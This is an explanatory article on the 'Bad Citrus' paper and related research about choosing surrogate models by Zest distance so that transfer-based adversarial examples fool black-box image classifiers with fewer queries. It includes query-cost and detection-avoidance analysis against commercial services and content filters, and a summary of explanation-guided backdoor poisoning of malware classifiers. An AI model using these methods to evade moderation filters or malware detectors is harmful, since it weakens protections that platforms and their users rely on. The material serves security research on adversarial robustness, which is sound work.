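# Bad Citrus: Severi, Pearce and Oprea on using model distances to make adversarial attacks cheaper

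## Why an attack built on one model can fool another: background and the 2019 study

*Bad Citrus*, by Giorgio Severi, Will Pearce and Alina Oprea, is a short paper about the cost of attacking image classifiers, the machine-learning models that sort pictures into categories. It came out in October 2022, when Severi and Oprea were at Northeastern University and Pearce was at Nvidia, and appeared the same year at ICMLA, a conference on applied machine learning. Severi and colleagues consider an attacker who wants a deployed classifier to give wrong answers, cannot look inside it, and pays for every image sent to it. They argue that the attacker can collect other classifiers, measure which is closest to the deployed one, and prepare the attack locally on the closest one. Images prepared on a close model fool the deployed classifier more often, so the attacker needs fewer paid requests overall.

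"Bad Citrus" relies on the fact that an attack built on one model often works on another. Oprea helped explain why in a 2019 study that supplies most of the theory behind the later paper.

### Evasion attacks and the two routes against a black box

A classifier gives an image a score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and people often see nothing wrong with it. According to a taxonomy of attacks that Oprea co-wrote, published by the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers demonstrated such examples against spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to use gradients to compute them for neural networks and other models.

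The gradient here is that of the loss, a number that is low when a model confidently gives the correct answer and high when it gives a wrong one. For a fixed model, the loss on an image depends on every pixel. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and so gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. An attacker can change the image in that direction, within a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attack allows. The l2 norm measures a change by its straight-line length, the l∞ norm by the largest change to any single pixel, and the l1 norm by the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes.

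Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack built from these parts. It computes the gradient at the current image and moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed image, and then it repeats the whole procedure. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.)

PGD computes its gradient from the model's internal weights, so the attacker needs access to them, which is called white-box access. Companies that sell predictions over the internet seldom grant it. Outsiders normally have black-box access, meaning they can see only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. They can still attack the model in two ways.

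One way to make an adversarial example is to search for it on the target itself, the deployed model that the attacker wants to fool. The attacker sends many slightly different versions of an image, each of which is a query, and observes how the answers change. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from them. If it returns only the winning label, the attacker can use a method such as HopSkipJump, which estimates a direction from answers near the decision boundary, the surface where the label flips. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is modest for one image, but the attacker has to search again for the next one. Severi and colleagues add that these methods tend to distort the image more than gradient-based ones, and that a large number of queries may trigger the owner's monitoring.

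The other route is transfer. The attacker runs PGD, or any other white-box attack, on a surrogate, which is a model the attacker holds, and sends only the finished images to the target. The attacker can prepare any number of adversarial examples this way without querying the target. However, the transfer rate, which is the share of those examples that also fool the target, varies a great deal between surrogates, and the attacker has no good way to predict it.

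Transfer is surprising at first, since two networks trained separately have quite different weights. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues offered a geometric explanation. For two small networks trained on handwritten digits, they looked for mutually perpendicular directions in which a limited push would fool the first network. They found about 44 per image on average, and about 25 of those also fooled the second network. They also found that, in the direction of an attack, one network's decision boundary was 1.64 units from the image on average, while the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 apart. A push that goes slightly past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second too.

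Tramèr and colleagues also showed that adversarial examples do not always transfer. They built a variant of the digit data on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both were easy to attack directly. Transfer thus depends on the models involved, and an attacker would like to know which properties of a surrogate make transfer succeed.

### How much of an attack carries over

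Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) addressed this question in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium. The group, which included Oprea, came from the University of Cagliari, the company Pluribus One and Northeastern University. They defined the transferability of an adversarial example as the target model's loss on it, and derived a simple formula for how much that loss rises.

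Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at an image x, and let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same image. If the attacker adds a small change δ, the target's loss is approximately linear in it:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The attacker does not know g and can only make δ as damaging as possible for the surrogate. Under the same approximation and an l2 budget, the best choice is a step of full length ε along the surrogate's gradient:

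δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Putting this δ into the first line gives the rise in the target's loss:

Δℓ = ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The gradient alignment is cos θ, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An attacker with white-box access follows g and gains ε‖g‖, so the alignment is the fraction of that gain that the transferred attack achieves. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction affects the result.

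For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the target's gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, and ε = 0.1.

| Gradient that the attacker follows | Change to the image | Alignment | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the target's own (white-box) | (0.06, 0.08) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (4, 3), a well-aligned surrogate | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| (5, 0), a poorly aligned surrogate | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.60 | 0.30 |

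The second row's value, for instance, is 0.08 × 3 + 0.06 × 4 = 0.48. The attack built on the surrogate with gradient (5, 0) wastes part of the budget because it changes only the first pixel, while the target is more sensitive to the second.

A rise of 0.48 in the loss causes a misclassification only if the image was close enough to the decision boundary. The linear approximation is reliable only for small changes or for models with little curvature. It is exact for a linear classifier with the loss that Demontis and colleagues used, but only a rough guide for a neural network under a large budget.

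They took three metrics from this analysis. The first is the size of the target's input gradients, S = ‖g‖, which measures how vulnerable the target is to begin with. The attacker cannot change it. It depends heavily on regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a model simple and its output smooth. Strongly regularised models have smaller input gradients. In the digit experiments described below, a white-box attack with ε = 1 raised the error of a weakly regularised linear support vector machine (SVM), a classic type of classifier, to 96%, but raised that of a strongly regularised one to only 19%.

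Gradient alignment, R = cos θ, is the second metric, and it describes a pair of models. The third, the variability of the surrogate's loss, does not appear in the formula. It is the variance of the loss at a given point when the attacker trains the surrogate again and again on fresh samples of the same kind of data:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

where ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss and E is the average over training sets. The reasoning behind it is that an attack like PGD climbs to a local peak of the surrogate's loss. If the peaks move whenever the training data change, then the peak that the attacker found is probably an accident of one training set, and the target, trained on other data, is unlikely to have a peak in the same place.

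S and V are meaningful only for comparing models trained with the same learning algorithm. In the digit experiments, for example, a logistic classifier had the largest input gradients but was not the easiest model to attack. Alignment can also compare models trained with different algorithms, so it can rank an SVM against a neural network as a surrogate for the same target.

### The experiments on digits and malware

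For the first test, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 784-pixel images from the standard MNIST collection. They trained the target and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images each and used another 1,000 images for testing. They repeated everything ten times with different splits of the data. They never queried the target, even to label the surrogate's training data.

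The surrogates came from five learning algorithms, each in a weakly regularised ("high-complexity") and a strongly regularised ("low-complexity") version with similar accuracy on clean images. The targets were the same ten kinds of model plus two random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The table gives the average error over the twelve targets on images prepared with ε = 2. Without an attack, the targets got 1 to 3% of images wrong.

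| Surrogate | High complexity | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic classifier | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 21% | 43% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% |

The simpler surrogate did better in every row, by a very large margin for the linear models and a moderate one for the neural network. The attacker did not need much data, since a low-complexity linear SVM trained on a fifth of the surrogate images still reached 64%.

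The alignment figures show where the advantage comes from. Two high-complexity linear SVMs trained on different images had an average alignment of only 0.14, while a low-complexity linear SVM had an alignment of 0.32 with the same high-complexity target. Images prepared on the low-complexity SVM raised the target's error to 80%, compared with 27% for images prepared on the second high-complexity SVM, so an attacker who matched the target's exact type and settings would have chosen the worse surrogate.

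Across all pairs of models, alignment correlated strongly with transfer. Demontis and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the target's error under the transferred attack by its error under a white-box attack. At ε = 1, this ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with alignment (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight line). They also report a correlation of 0.99 between alignment and how similarly the two attacks changed the images. The first correlation is better evidence because it is based on the target's errors. The second is less impressive, since for a linear classifier the change to an image is little more than the gradient rescaled.

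The second test used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android applications. Each application is represented as a list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests, and the researchers kept the 5,000 most informative features. They attacked 1,000 malware samples by adding up to 30 features to each and removing none, so that the malware would keep working. The pattern was the same but weaker. With 30 added features, the low-complexity linear SVM missed 62% of the malware on average and the high-complexity one missed 43%; for neural networks the figures were 62% and 58%. The correlation between alignment and the error ratio, measured with 5 added features, fell to 0.69.

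Random forests behaved differently in the two tests, for a reason that has little to do with gradients. On the digits, attacks built on almost any surrogate raised their error to around 50%, even at ε = 1. The researchers found a tree that decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, a change too small to see. An l2 attack alters almost every pixel slightly, so it crosses a threshold like this in nearly every tree. The malware attack changed only a few features, and the forests resisted it much better.

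The 2019 study used small models on problems with two categories, and later work has qualified its rule in favour of simple surrogates. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, worked with larger image networks and describe their results as partly conflicting with the rule. They studied surrogates that had seen adversarial examples during training. Mild training of this kind improved transfer. Strong training made the surrogate even smoother but worsened transfer, because the surrogate's gradients became less aligned with the target's. In the 2019 experiments, smoothness and alignment mostly rose together, so an attacker could aim for one and get the other. Zhang and colleagues found that alignment can fall as smoothness rises, which makes it more important to know the alignment itself.

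The 2019 study also covered poisoning attacks, in which the attacker corrupts a model's training data instead of its inputs. The best surrogates for these attacks generally had the same level of regularisation as the target, and good alignment mattered more than a stable loss.

### What the 2019 attacker could not measure

The advice to use a simple surrogate is too general to help an attacker choose the best of a dozen reasonable candidates for a particular target. Alignment would identify the best one, and it is quick to compute because it requires no trial attack. But computing it requires the target's gradient, and Demontis and colleagues acknowledged that alignment "cannot be directly measured in black-box scenarios".

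The attacker in the 2019 study knows the format of the inputs and can gather data similar to the target's training data, but cannot query the target and so learns nothing from it before the attack. The study describes this as the most realistic setting, and it suits a system that outsiders cannot reach. Severi and colleagues also describe their own setting as one of the most realistic, but their attacker pays a fixed price per query and receives the target's scores in return, as with a commercial prediction service.

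An attacker could in principle use paid queries to work out the alignment by brightening one pixel at a time and noting how the scores change. For a single digit image of 784 pixels, this takes 785 queries, about as many as searching for an adversarial example directly. Severi and colleagues instead use the queries to measure the Zest distance, which is how differently two models respond to altered copies of the same images, and choose the surrogate with the smallest distance. *Bad Lemon*, the code repository for their experiments, describes the method as "gray-box" because the attacker needs some training points as well as the target's scores. The attacker in the 2019 study also needs suitable data, but learns nothing about the target before choosing a surrogate.

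## Measuring the distance between models, and the test on thirteen image classifiers

Jia, Chen and colleagues introduced the Zest distance for defensive uses in *A Zest of LIME*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. A company may suspect that a rival's classifier is a stolen copy of its own, or somebody may want to check that a model has forgotten training data its owner agreed to delete (machine unlearning). Both uses require measuring how alike two models are, and the obvious ways of doing so have drawbacks.

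Comparing the models' internal weights works only if both have the same architecture, and it can mislead even then. As Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, shuffling the neurons within a layer produces a very different list of weights for a network that gives exactly the same answers. Comparing the models' answers works for any two classifiers, but the result depends heavily on the choice of images. Zest is a compromise between the two methods that compares the weights of simple linear models fitted to each classifier's answers.

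### How Zest turns a classifier into a list of numbers

The linear models come from LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people decide whether to trust a model. In one of their examples, a text classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject.

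For an image, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, sends them to the classifier and records the score for a category. Finally, it looks for the weights w that best predict these scores from the list of visible patches, by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w · m)²

Here z is a masked copy, f(z) is the classifier's score for it, and m is a list with a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every grey one. The factor π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original image, so the fit is most accurate near that image. A patch gets a large weight if hiding it lowers the score a lot.

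Zest repeats the procedure for N reference images, 128 by default, with 1,000 masked copies of each. It then joins the weights from all the images into one vector, the classifier's signature. If two classifiers receive the same images with the same patches, their signatures can be compared entry by entry, whatever their architectures.

Suppose there is only one reference image, with three patches and one category. The three classifiers below all give the intact image a score of 3, so comparing those scores would show no difference.

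| Classifier | Intact image | Patch 1 hidden | Patch 2 hidden | Patch 3 hidden | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | (2, 1, 0) |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | (0, 1, 2) |

The cosine distance between two signatures u and v is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

For A and B, u · v is 4 and both vectors have length √5, so the distance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. For A and C, u · v is 1 and the distance is 0.8. A and B rely mostly on the same part of the picture, while C relies on a patch that the other two don't use.

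The L∞ distance is the largest difference in any single entry, which is 1 for A and B and 2 for A and C. Unlike the cosine distance, it depends on scale. A classifier with signature (4, 2, 0) would have a cosine distance of 0 from A, because the proportions are the same, but an L∞ distance of 2. The L∞ distance also depends on one entry out of thousands, so a single odd fit can change it, whereas the cosine distance uses all the entries.

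Signatures may carry information about attacks because LIME weights are related to gradients. If a classifier's score were exactly linear in the pixels, hiding a patch would change the score by the sum, over its pixels, of gradient times difference from grey. In that case, a LIME weight coarsely summarizes the gradient, and the cosine between two signatures is roughly analogous to the gradient alignment that Demontis and colleagues used.

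However, the summary loses detail. Suppose a patch has two pixels, both one unit brighter than grey. A model with gradient (1, 0) and a model with gradient (0, 1) would give this patch the same weight, yet their gradients are at right angles, and an attack that follows one would do nothing to the other. PGD can exploit such pixel-level detail, which Zest cannot detect. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge related limits. For example, patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", and a linear fit may be unfaithful where the model is strongly curved. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether signatures predict transfer.

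Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, tested Zest at its original job of detecting stolen models, with a budget of 100 queries, far below its usual number. With the threshold set to falsely flag at most 5% of unrelated models, Zest detected every unmodified copy, 74% of the models that a thief had trained on the original's scores, and 38% of those trained on its labels alone. A simple check of whether the suspect repeats the original's mistakes did at least as well on every kind of theft. These results give only limited guidance on choosing a surrogate, because an attacker needs to rank models that are not copies of the target.

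### The attacker's procedure and two hypotheses

The method in *Bad Citrus* adds little to Zest. The attacker computes and stores a signature for every surrogate, then gets the target's signature by querying it with masked copies of the same reference images. The attacker then runs PGD on the surrogate whose signature is nearest to the target's.

Severi and colleagues define the attacker's aim as fooling the target with as many adversarial examples as possible. In symbols, the attacker would like the surrogate p that maximises

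A(p) = the number of images i for which f(aᵢ) ≠ yᵢ

where f is the target, aᵢ is the adversarial example made on p from image i, and yᵢ is the correct label. The procedure never computes A(p). It minimises the distance between p and f instead, in the hope that the same surrogate comes out on top.

Two hypotheses support this substitution. H1 is that models with similar architectures have smaller Zest distances on average. H2 is that a surrogate's Zest distance from the target is negatively correlated with the transfer rate. The attack relies on H2. H1 is more of a check that the distance measures something sensible.

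Severi and colleagues state that LIME does not apply to a service that returns only the winning label. The original method by Ribeiro and colleagues does allow the classifier's output to be a yes-or-no indicator instead of a probability, but a label alone gives much less information per query than a probability.

### What the thirteen classifiers showed

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories, and 13 classifiers that others had already trained on it. Ten of the classifiers came from three architecture families, with three DenseNets, three ResNets and four VGG networks. The other three were GoogLeNet, Inception v3 and MobileNet v2. The number in a name such as DenseNet-161 is the number of layers. Severi and colleagues treated each model in turn as the target and the other 12 as surrogates.

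Severi, Pearce and Oprea made all the adversarial examples from the same 100 test images, which every model had classified correctly. The attack was PGD with an l∞ budget of 0.1, steps of 0.02 and five random restarts, and any wrong answer counted as a success. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model they attacked directly except VGG-19.

H1 holds up well under the cosine distance. Of the ten models with relatives in the set, nine were closest to a model from their own family, whereas choosing at random would give about two. The exception was ResNet-50, which was closest to DenseNet-169. Under the L∞ distance, only five of the ten were closest to a relative.

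The averages, computed from the distances in the appendix of Severi and colleagues, show the same contrast. In cosine distance, two models from the same family are 0.16 apart on average, compared with 0.26 for two models from different families. In L∞ distance, the averages are nearly the same, at 3.62 and 3.81. Some families are also closer to each other than others in cosine distance. DenseNets and ResNets are 0.17 apart on average, almost as close as members of one family, while the VGG networks are 0.29 from both.

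For H2, Severi and colleagues began with one randomly chosen target, DenseNet-161, and found a correlation of −0.871 between cosine distance and transfer rate. The L∞ distance gave −0.746. The correlation was also negative at a larger and a smaller budget. They then repeated the test at the middle budget for all 13 targets:

| Target | Correlation, cosine distance | Correlation, L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
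| DenseNet-121 | −0.830 | −0.435 |
| DenseNet-161 | −0.871 | −0.746 |
| DenseNet-169 | −0.814 | −0.641 |
| ResNet-18 | −0.765 | −0.703 |
| ResNet-34 | −0.734 | −0.513 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.743 | −0.483 |
| VGG-11 | 0.026 | −0.244 |
| VGG-13 | −0.355 | 0.124 |
| VGG-16 | −0.724 | −0.157 |
| VGG-19 | −0.725 | −0.671 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.440 | −0.499 |
| Inception v3 | −0.632 | −0.218 |
| MobileNet v2 | −0.111 | −0.527 |
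| Mean | −0.594 | −0.439 |

DenseNet-161 has the strongest correlation of any target under both distances, so the means are a fairer summary than the figure of −0.871. Even so, nine of the 13 correlations under the cosine distance are stronger than −0.6. Averaged over the targets, a linear fit on the distance explains about 43% of the variance in transfer rates.

Severi and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to VGG-11, which was seldom fooled by adversarial examples from any other model. If no surrogate works well, a distance has little variation to predict. Small input gradients may explain VGG-11's resistance, since the formula from the 2019 study implies that a target with small gradients is hard to attack from any surrogate, but the researchers did not measure the gradients. VGG-11 explains only a little of the shortfall, because leaving it out as a target moves the mean under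 the cosine distance only from −0.594 to −0.645, and the results for MobileNet and VGG-13 remain weak.

More encouragingly for the attacker, cutting the number of reference images, N, from 128 to 32 gives about as much information about transfer under the cosine distance, with a quarter of the queries. The mean correlation is −0.594 at N = 128, −0.582 at N = 64 and −0.591 at N = 32, and no single target's value changes by more than 0.1. The L∞ results are much less stable. Between N = 128 and N = 32, the correlation rises from −0.483 to 0.053 for ResNet-50 and falls from −0.157 to −0.721 for VGG-16.

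The L∞ distances themselves are unstable too. The distance between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 rises from 2.91 to 4.31 when N drops from 128 to 32. Dropping images from a fixed set can only lower a maximum or leave it unchanged, so the smaller run must have included some different images or masks. These figures support Severi and colleagues' recommendation to use the cosine distance.

### Whether the nearest model is the best surrogate

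Each correlation rests on 12 surrogates. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% interval of about −0.96 to −0.59 for the correlation of −0.871, and −0.87 to −0.03 for a single correlation of −0.594. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the 12 surrogates are independent, and three DenseNets hardly are. The consistent sign across targets is better evidence for H2 than any one coefficient, although the 13 tests are not independent either, because they share the same models.

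VGG-19 may also make some of the correlations look stronger than they should. It is the farthest surrogate in cosine distance, or tied for the farthest, for all nine models outside the VGG family, and a point at the far end of the range has a lot of influence on a correlation. It is also the only model on which PGD fell short of 90% success, so examples made on it may transfer poorly partly because they were weak to begin with. The paper does not give the correlations without VGG-19.

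The budget also limits the result. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 allows every pixel to change by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, and Severi and colleagues describe the changes as visible. Robustness tests on CIFAR-10 commonly use a budget of 8 levels. That is close to their smallest setting, 0.032, but they tried it only with DenseNet-161 as the target, so the evidence from all 13 targets is about fairly conspicuous changes.

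The most important gap lies between a correlation and a choice. An attacker uses one surrogate, the nearest, and a strong correlation over 12 models is compatible with the nearest being second or third best. The example runs in the *Bad Lemon* repository include one case of each kind. In the first, the target is DenseNet-121 and there are five surrogates:

| Surrogate | Cosine distance | L∞ distance | Transfer rate |
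|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 0.141 | 2.53 | 51% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.145 | 2.91 | 41% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.180 | 3.14 | 31% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.262 | 3.66 | 11% |
| VGG-11 | 0.285 | 4.06 | 29% |

Here the nearest model also transfers best, beating the five-model average of 33% by 18 percentage points. Distance does not rank the models perfectly, since VGG-11 is farther away than GoogLeNet but transfers much better.

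In the second run, the target is DenseNet-161. The nearest surrogate by cosine distance, the measure the paper recommends, is DenseNet-121, which has the second-best transfer rate at 42%. The best surrogate is DenseNet-169, at 52%, and it is the nearest by L∞, the measure the paper advises against. The two surrogates' cosine distances from the target are 0.141 and 0.146, a very small difference to base a choice on. A transfer rate measured on 100 images also has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, so the attacker's loss may be smaller than it looks.

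The results suggest that Zest is good at roughly sorting surrogates. It can show that a target resembles the DenseNets and ResNets more than the VGG networks, which an attacker without inside knowledge would not otherwise know. There is much less evidence that it can pick the best of several similar models. The surrogate most like the target also may not be the most useful. In the 2019 digit experiments, a simpler surrogate did far better than one with the target's exact type and settings.

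Severi and colleagues do not report how often the nearest surrogate was the best across all 13 targets, or by how much it beat a surrogate chosen at random. Those figures would settle how useful the distance is in practice. The run with five surrogates suggests that the gain can be large, but those five were picked by hand for a demonstration.

### Explanation tools in an attacker's hands

LIME was meant to help people understand models, and Severi and colleagues note that their work shows how attackers might use such tools. Severi and Oprea had already shown this in a different setting, with two colleagues from industry. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020, presented at USENIX Security in 2021) describes an attacker who adds harmless programs with the same unusual combination of features to the training data. The classifier learns to treat that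 combination as a sign of harmless software, so it misses malware that carries it. The researchers chose the features using SHAP, an explanation method related to LIME that estimates how far each feature pushes a decision towards "malicious" or "harmless". In the most successful version against one Windows malware classifier, they poisoned 1% of the training data and set 8 of 2,351 features. The classifier then recognised less than 3% of the marked malware, all of which an unpoisoned version had caught. That attacker could change features at will and had full access to the model. When the researchers used only the 17 features they could edit in real program files, and obtained SHAP values purely through queries, the poisoned classifier still caught about 45%. An anomaly detector removed all 6,000 poisoned samples when the combination was conspicuous, but only 204 when the researchers had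 copied it from genuine harmless programs.

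## The trial on a commercial classifier, and what the method costs

The 13 classifiers in the main experiment were all public models with known architectures. Severi and colleagues also tried their method on a target more like the ones an attacker would face, a CIFAR-10 classifier that an unnamed commercial cloud service had trained with automated tools. They did not know the classifier's architecture or training settings, and they could use it only by sending images through the service's programming interface (API).

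### The trial

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the classifier had a precision of 88% (the share of its answers that were right) and a recall of 81.5% (the share of the right answers that it found). Computing its signature took 1,000 masked copies of each reference image, which meant 128,000 queries for 128 images and 32,000 for 32. The researchers then sent the classifier the adversarial examples they had already made on the public models with ε = 0.1.

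The researchers had to submit the adversarial examples as JPG files, a format that loses numerical precision, and the conversion made them less effective. The classifier also classified only 92 of the 100 original images correctly, so the researchers measured the drop in its accuracy under attack to avoid counting mistakes it would have made anyway.

The correlation between distance and transfer was still clearly negative for both signature sizes, especially with the cosine distance. Severi and colleagues show this result only in plots. They do not give a coefficient or name the nearest surrogate in the text, so it is hard to tell whether the correlation was as strong as for DenseNet-161 or closer to the average of −0.594.

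The trial suggests that the method can work on an unknown architecture. It is weaker evidence that the method works when the training data is unknown, because the target was trained on the same dataset as the surrogates. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and concluded that attackers can usually get plenty of somewhat similar data, but are unlikely to get data from the same source as the target's. They also cite evidence that attacks can become much less successful when the attacker's data doesn't overlap with the target's.

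### The case for paying once

*Bad Citrus* argues that its method is more efficient because the attacker has to obtain the target's signature only once, however many images they attack, whereas a search on the target requires queries for every image.

Computing the surrogates' signatures requires no paid queries, and the attacker can reuse the signatures against later targets. The attacker can also add models from public collections or newly trained ones to the library over time. Severi and colleagues expect an economy of scale, because a larger library is more likely to contain a model close to the next target.

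This is a good argument for a long campaign against one target, or for a series of campaigns against similar ones. But each new target needs its own signature, and an old target needs a new one if its owner retrains it. The library is also useful only against targets that do a similar task to its own models, so a collection of CIFAR-10 models, which recognise animals and vehicles, would be little help against a filter for violent images.

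### When the signature pays for itself

Severi and colleagues do not calculate how many images an attacker must process before the signature becomes the cheaper option. A rough answer follows from their query counts. Let q be the number of queries that a search on the target needs per image, and t the transfer rate from the chosen surrogate. The signature breaks even when the attacker has prepared m images, where

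m = 1,000 × N / (q × t)

The formula ignores the single query needed to submit each finished image, and it assumes that the search always succeeds.

For q, we can take the 2,000 queries per image that Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon used in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023). They found this was enough for three label-only attacks to converge. With perfect transfer, the signature then breaks even at 64 images for N = 128 and at 16 for N = 32. If only half the examples transfer, the figures double to 128 and 32. A campaign of a few hundred images would easily save more queries than the signature uses.

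But the answer depends heavily on the attack used for comparison. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) measured the median number of queries that several label-only attacks needed on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 8 brightness levels. HopSkipJump needed 3,591 and the simpler RayS needed 328. Suya and colleagues mention some attacks that use the target's scores and succeed on many images in fewer than 100 queries.

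| Attack that searches on the target | Queries per image | Break-even, N = 128 | Break-even, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast score-based attack | 100 | 1,280 images | 320 images |
| RayS | 328 | 390 images | 98 images |
| Label-only attack, as run by Maho and colleagues | 2,000 | 64 images | 16 images |
| HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 36 images | 9 images |

The table assumes perfect transfer, so the figures double if only half the examples transfer. The first row is arguably the fairest comparison, since the attacker in *Bad Citrus* receives scores and has no reason to ignore them. The main experiment also allowed changes of about 25 brightness levels, which should make a direct search easier than in the ImageNet tests. The signature can still be more efficient than a direct search, but the attacker may have to target hundreds or thousands of images.

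### Trying every surrogate instead

A simpler way for the attacker to choose a surrogate is to make 100 adversarial examples on each of the 13 models, send them all to the target and see which model's examples work best. This takes 1,300 queries. A signature takes about 98 times as many with N = 128 and about 25 times as many with N = 32.

Trying the surrogates also gives a direct estimate of the transfer rate, which the attacker wants to be high, whereas the Zest distance is only correlated with it. A trial works even if the target returns only labels, and any example that succeeds is already usable. With 100 images per model, the estimates are rough but precise enough to tell a good surrogate from a bad one.

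*Bad Citrus* does not test this alternative as a way of choosing a surrogate. But to plot transfer rates for the commercial classifier, Severi and colleagues had to send it the examples made on each surrogate. If they used all 13 models and all 100 images, they ran this same trial to check the signature.

One advantage of the signature is that it takes the same number of queries whatever the size of the library. At 100 trials per model, it takes fewer queries than testing each model directly once the attacker has more than 1,280 candidates (N = 128) or 320 (N = 32). The experiments use far fewer candidates, and an attacker with that many could first discard the ones that transfer badly to the other models in the library, without using any queries.

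Fewer queries might also be enough to compute a signature. Severi and colleagues reduced the number of reference images but always made 1,000 masked copies of each. To match the 1,300 queries of the direct trial with 32 images, they could make only about 40 copies of each, and they did not test whether such a small signature still predicts transfer. Maho and colleagues propose a different similarity measure that needs only a few preliminary queries to the target.

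### The price in dollars

As of July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists a charge of $0.001 per image for the first million images a month that a customer sends to the company's ready-made image labelling service. At that rate the options cost:

| What the attacker buys | Queries | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, N = 128 | 128,000 | $128.00 |
| Signature, N = 32 | 32,000 | $32.00 |
| 100 trials on each of 13 surrogates | 1,300 | $1.30 |
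| Search on the target, 100 images at 2,000 queries each | 200,000 | $200.00 |

Google's prices are similar. Under Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, the first 1,000 label detections a month are free and the next detections cost $1.50 per 1,000, so the larger signature would cost about $190.

These services use the provider's own general models. For a classifier trained on a customer's images, like the one in the trial, AWS and Google Cloud charge by the hour. AWS charges $4 for each hour the model runs. One of its pricing examples implies about 10,000 images an hour, so the larger signature would take about 13 hours and cost $51. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* lists a rate of $1.375 an hour for an image classifier trained with its automated tools, whether or not anyone sends it images.

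The customer who runs the model pays the hourly bill. An outsider who reaches the model through the customer's website may pay nothing per image, or whatever the customer charges. *Bad Citrus* assumes that the attacker pays a fixed price per query, which therefore fits ready-made services better than custom classifiers. Where the assumption holds, the sums are small. Saving $100 on queries would hardly affect whether somebody attacks a valuable target, so using fewer queries probably matters more for saving time and avoiding attention than for saving money.

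### Queries that attract attention

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that counting all queries equally is a mistake when the target is a security filter. A harmless holiday photo uploaded to a social network costs the sender almost nothing, but an image that the filter flags as forbidden may lead to a suspended account. They write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

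where c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook, for instance, restricted an account for a day after seven violations but accepted 1,000 photos in a single album.

Attacks that search on the target do badly by this measure, because half or more of their queries are flagged. RayS needed 328 queries per image, of which 244 were flagged. In a test on a commercial detector of sexual images, it needed 172 flagged queries for a typical image, so an attacker allowed seven violations per account would use up about 25 accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that preparing a transfer attack causes no flagged queries, although such attacks have limited success.

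Their formula makes the comparison much more favourable to *Bad Citrus*. Suppose a flagged query counts as 1,000 ordinary ones, and the reference images are harmless, so the filter flags none of the masked copies. Fooling the filter on one image with RayS then takes the equivalent of about 244,000 ordinary queries, almost twice as many as the larger signature requires.

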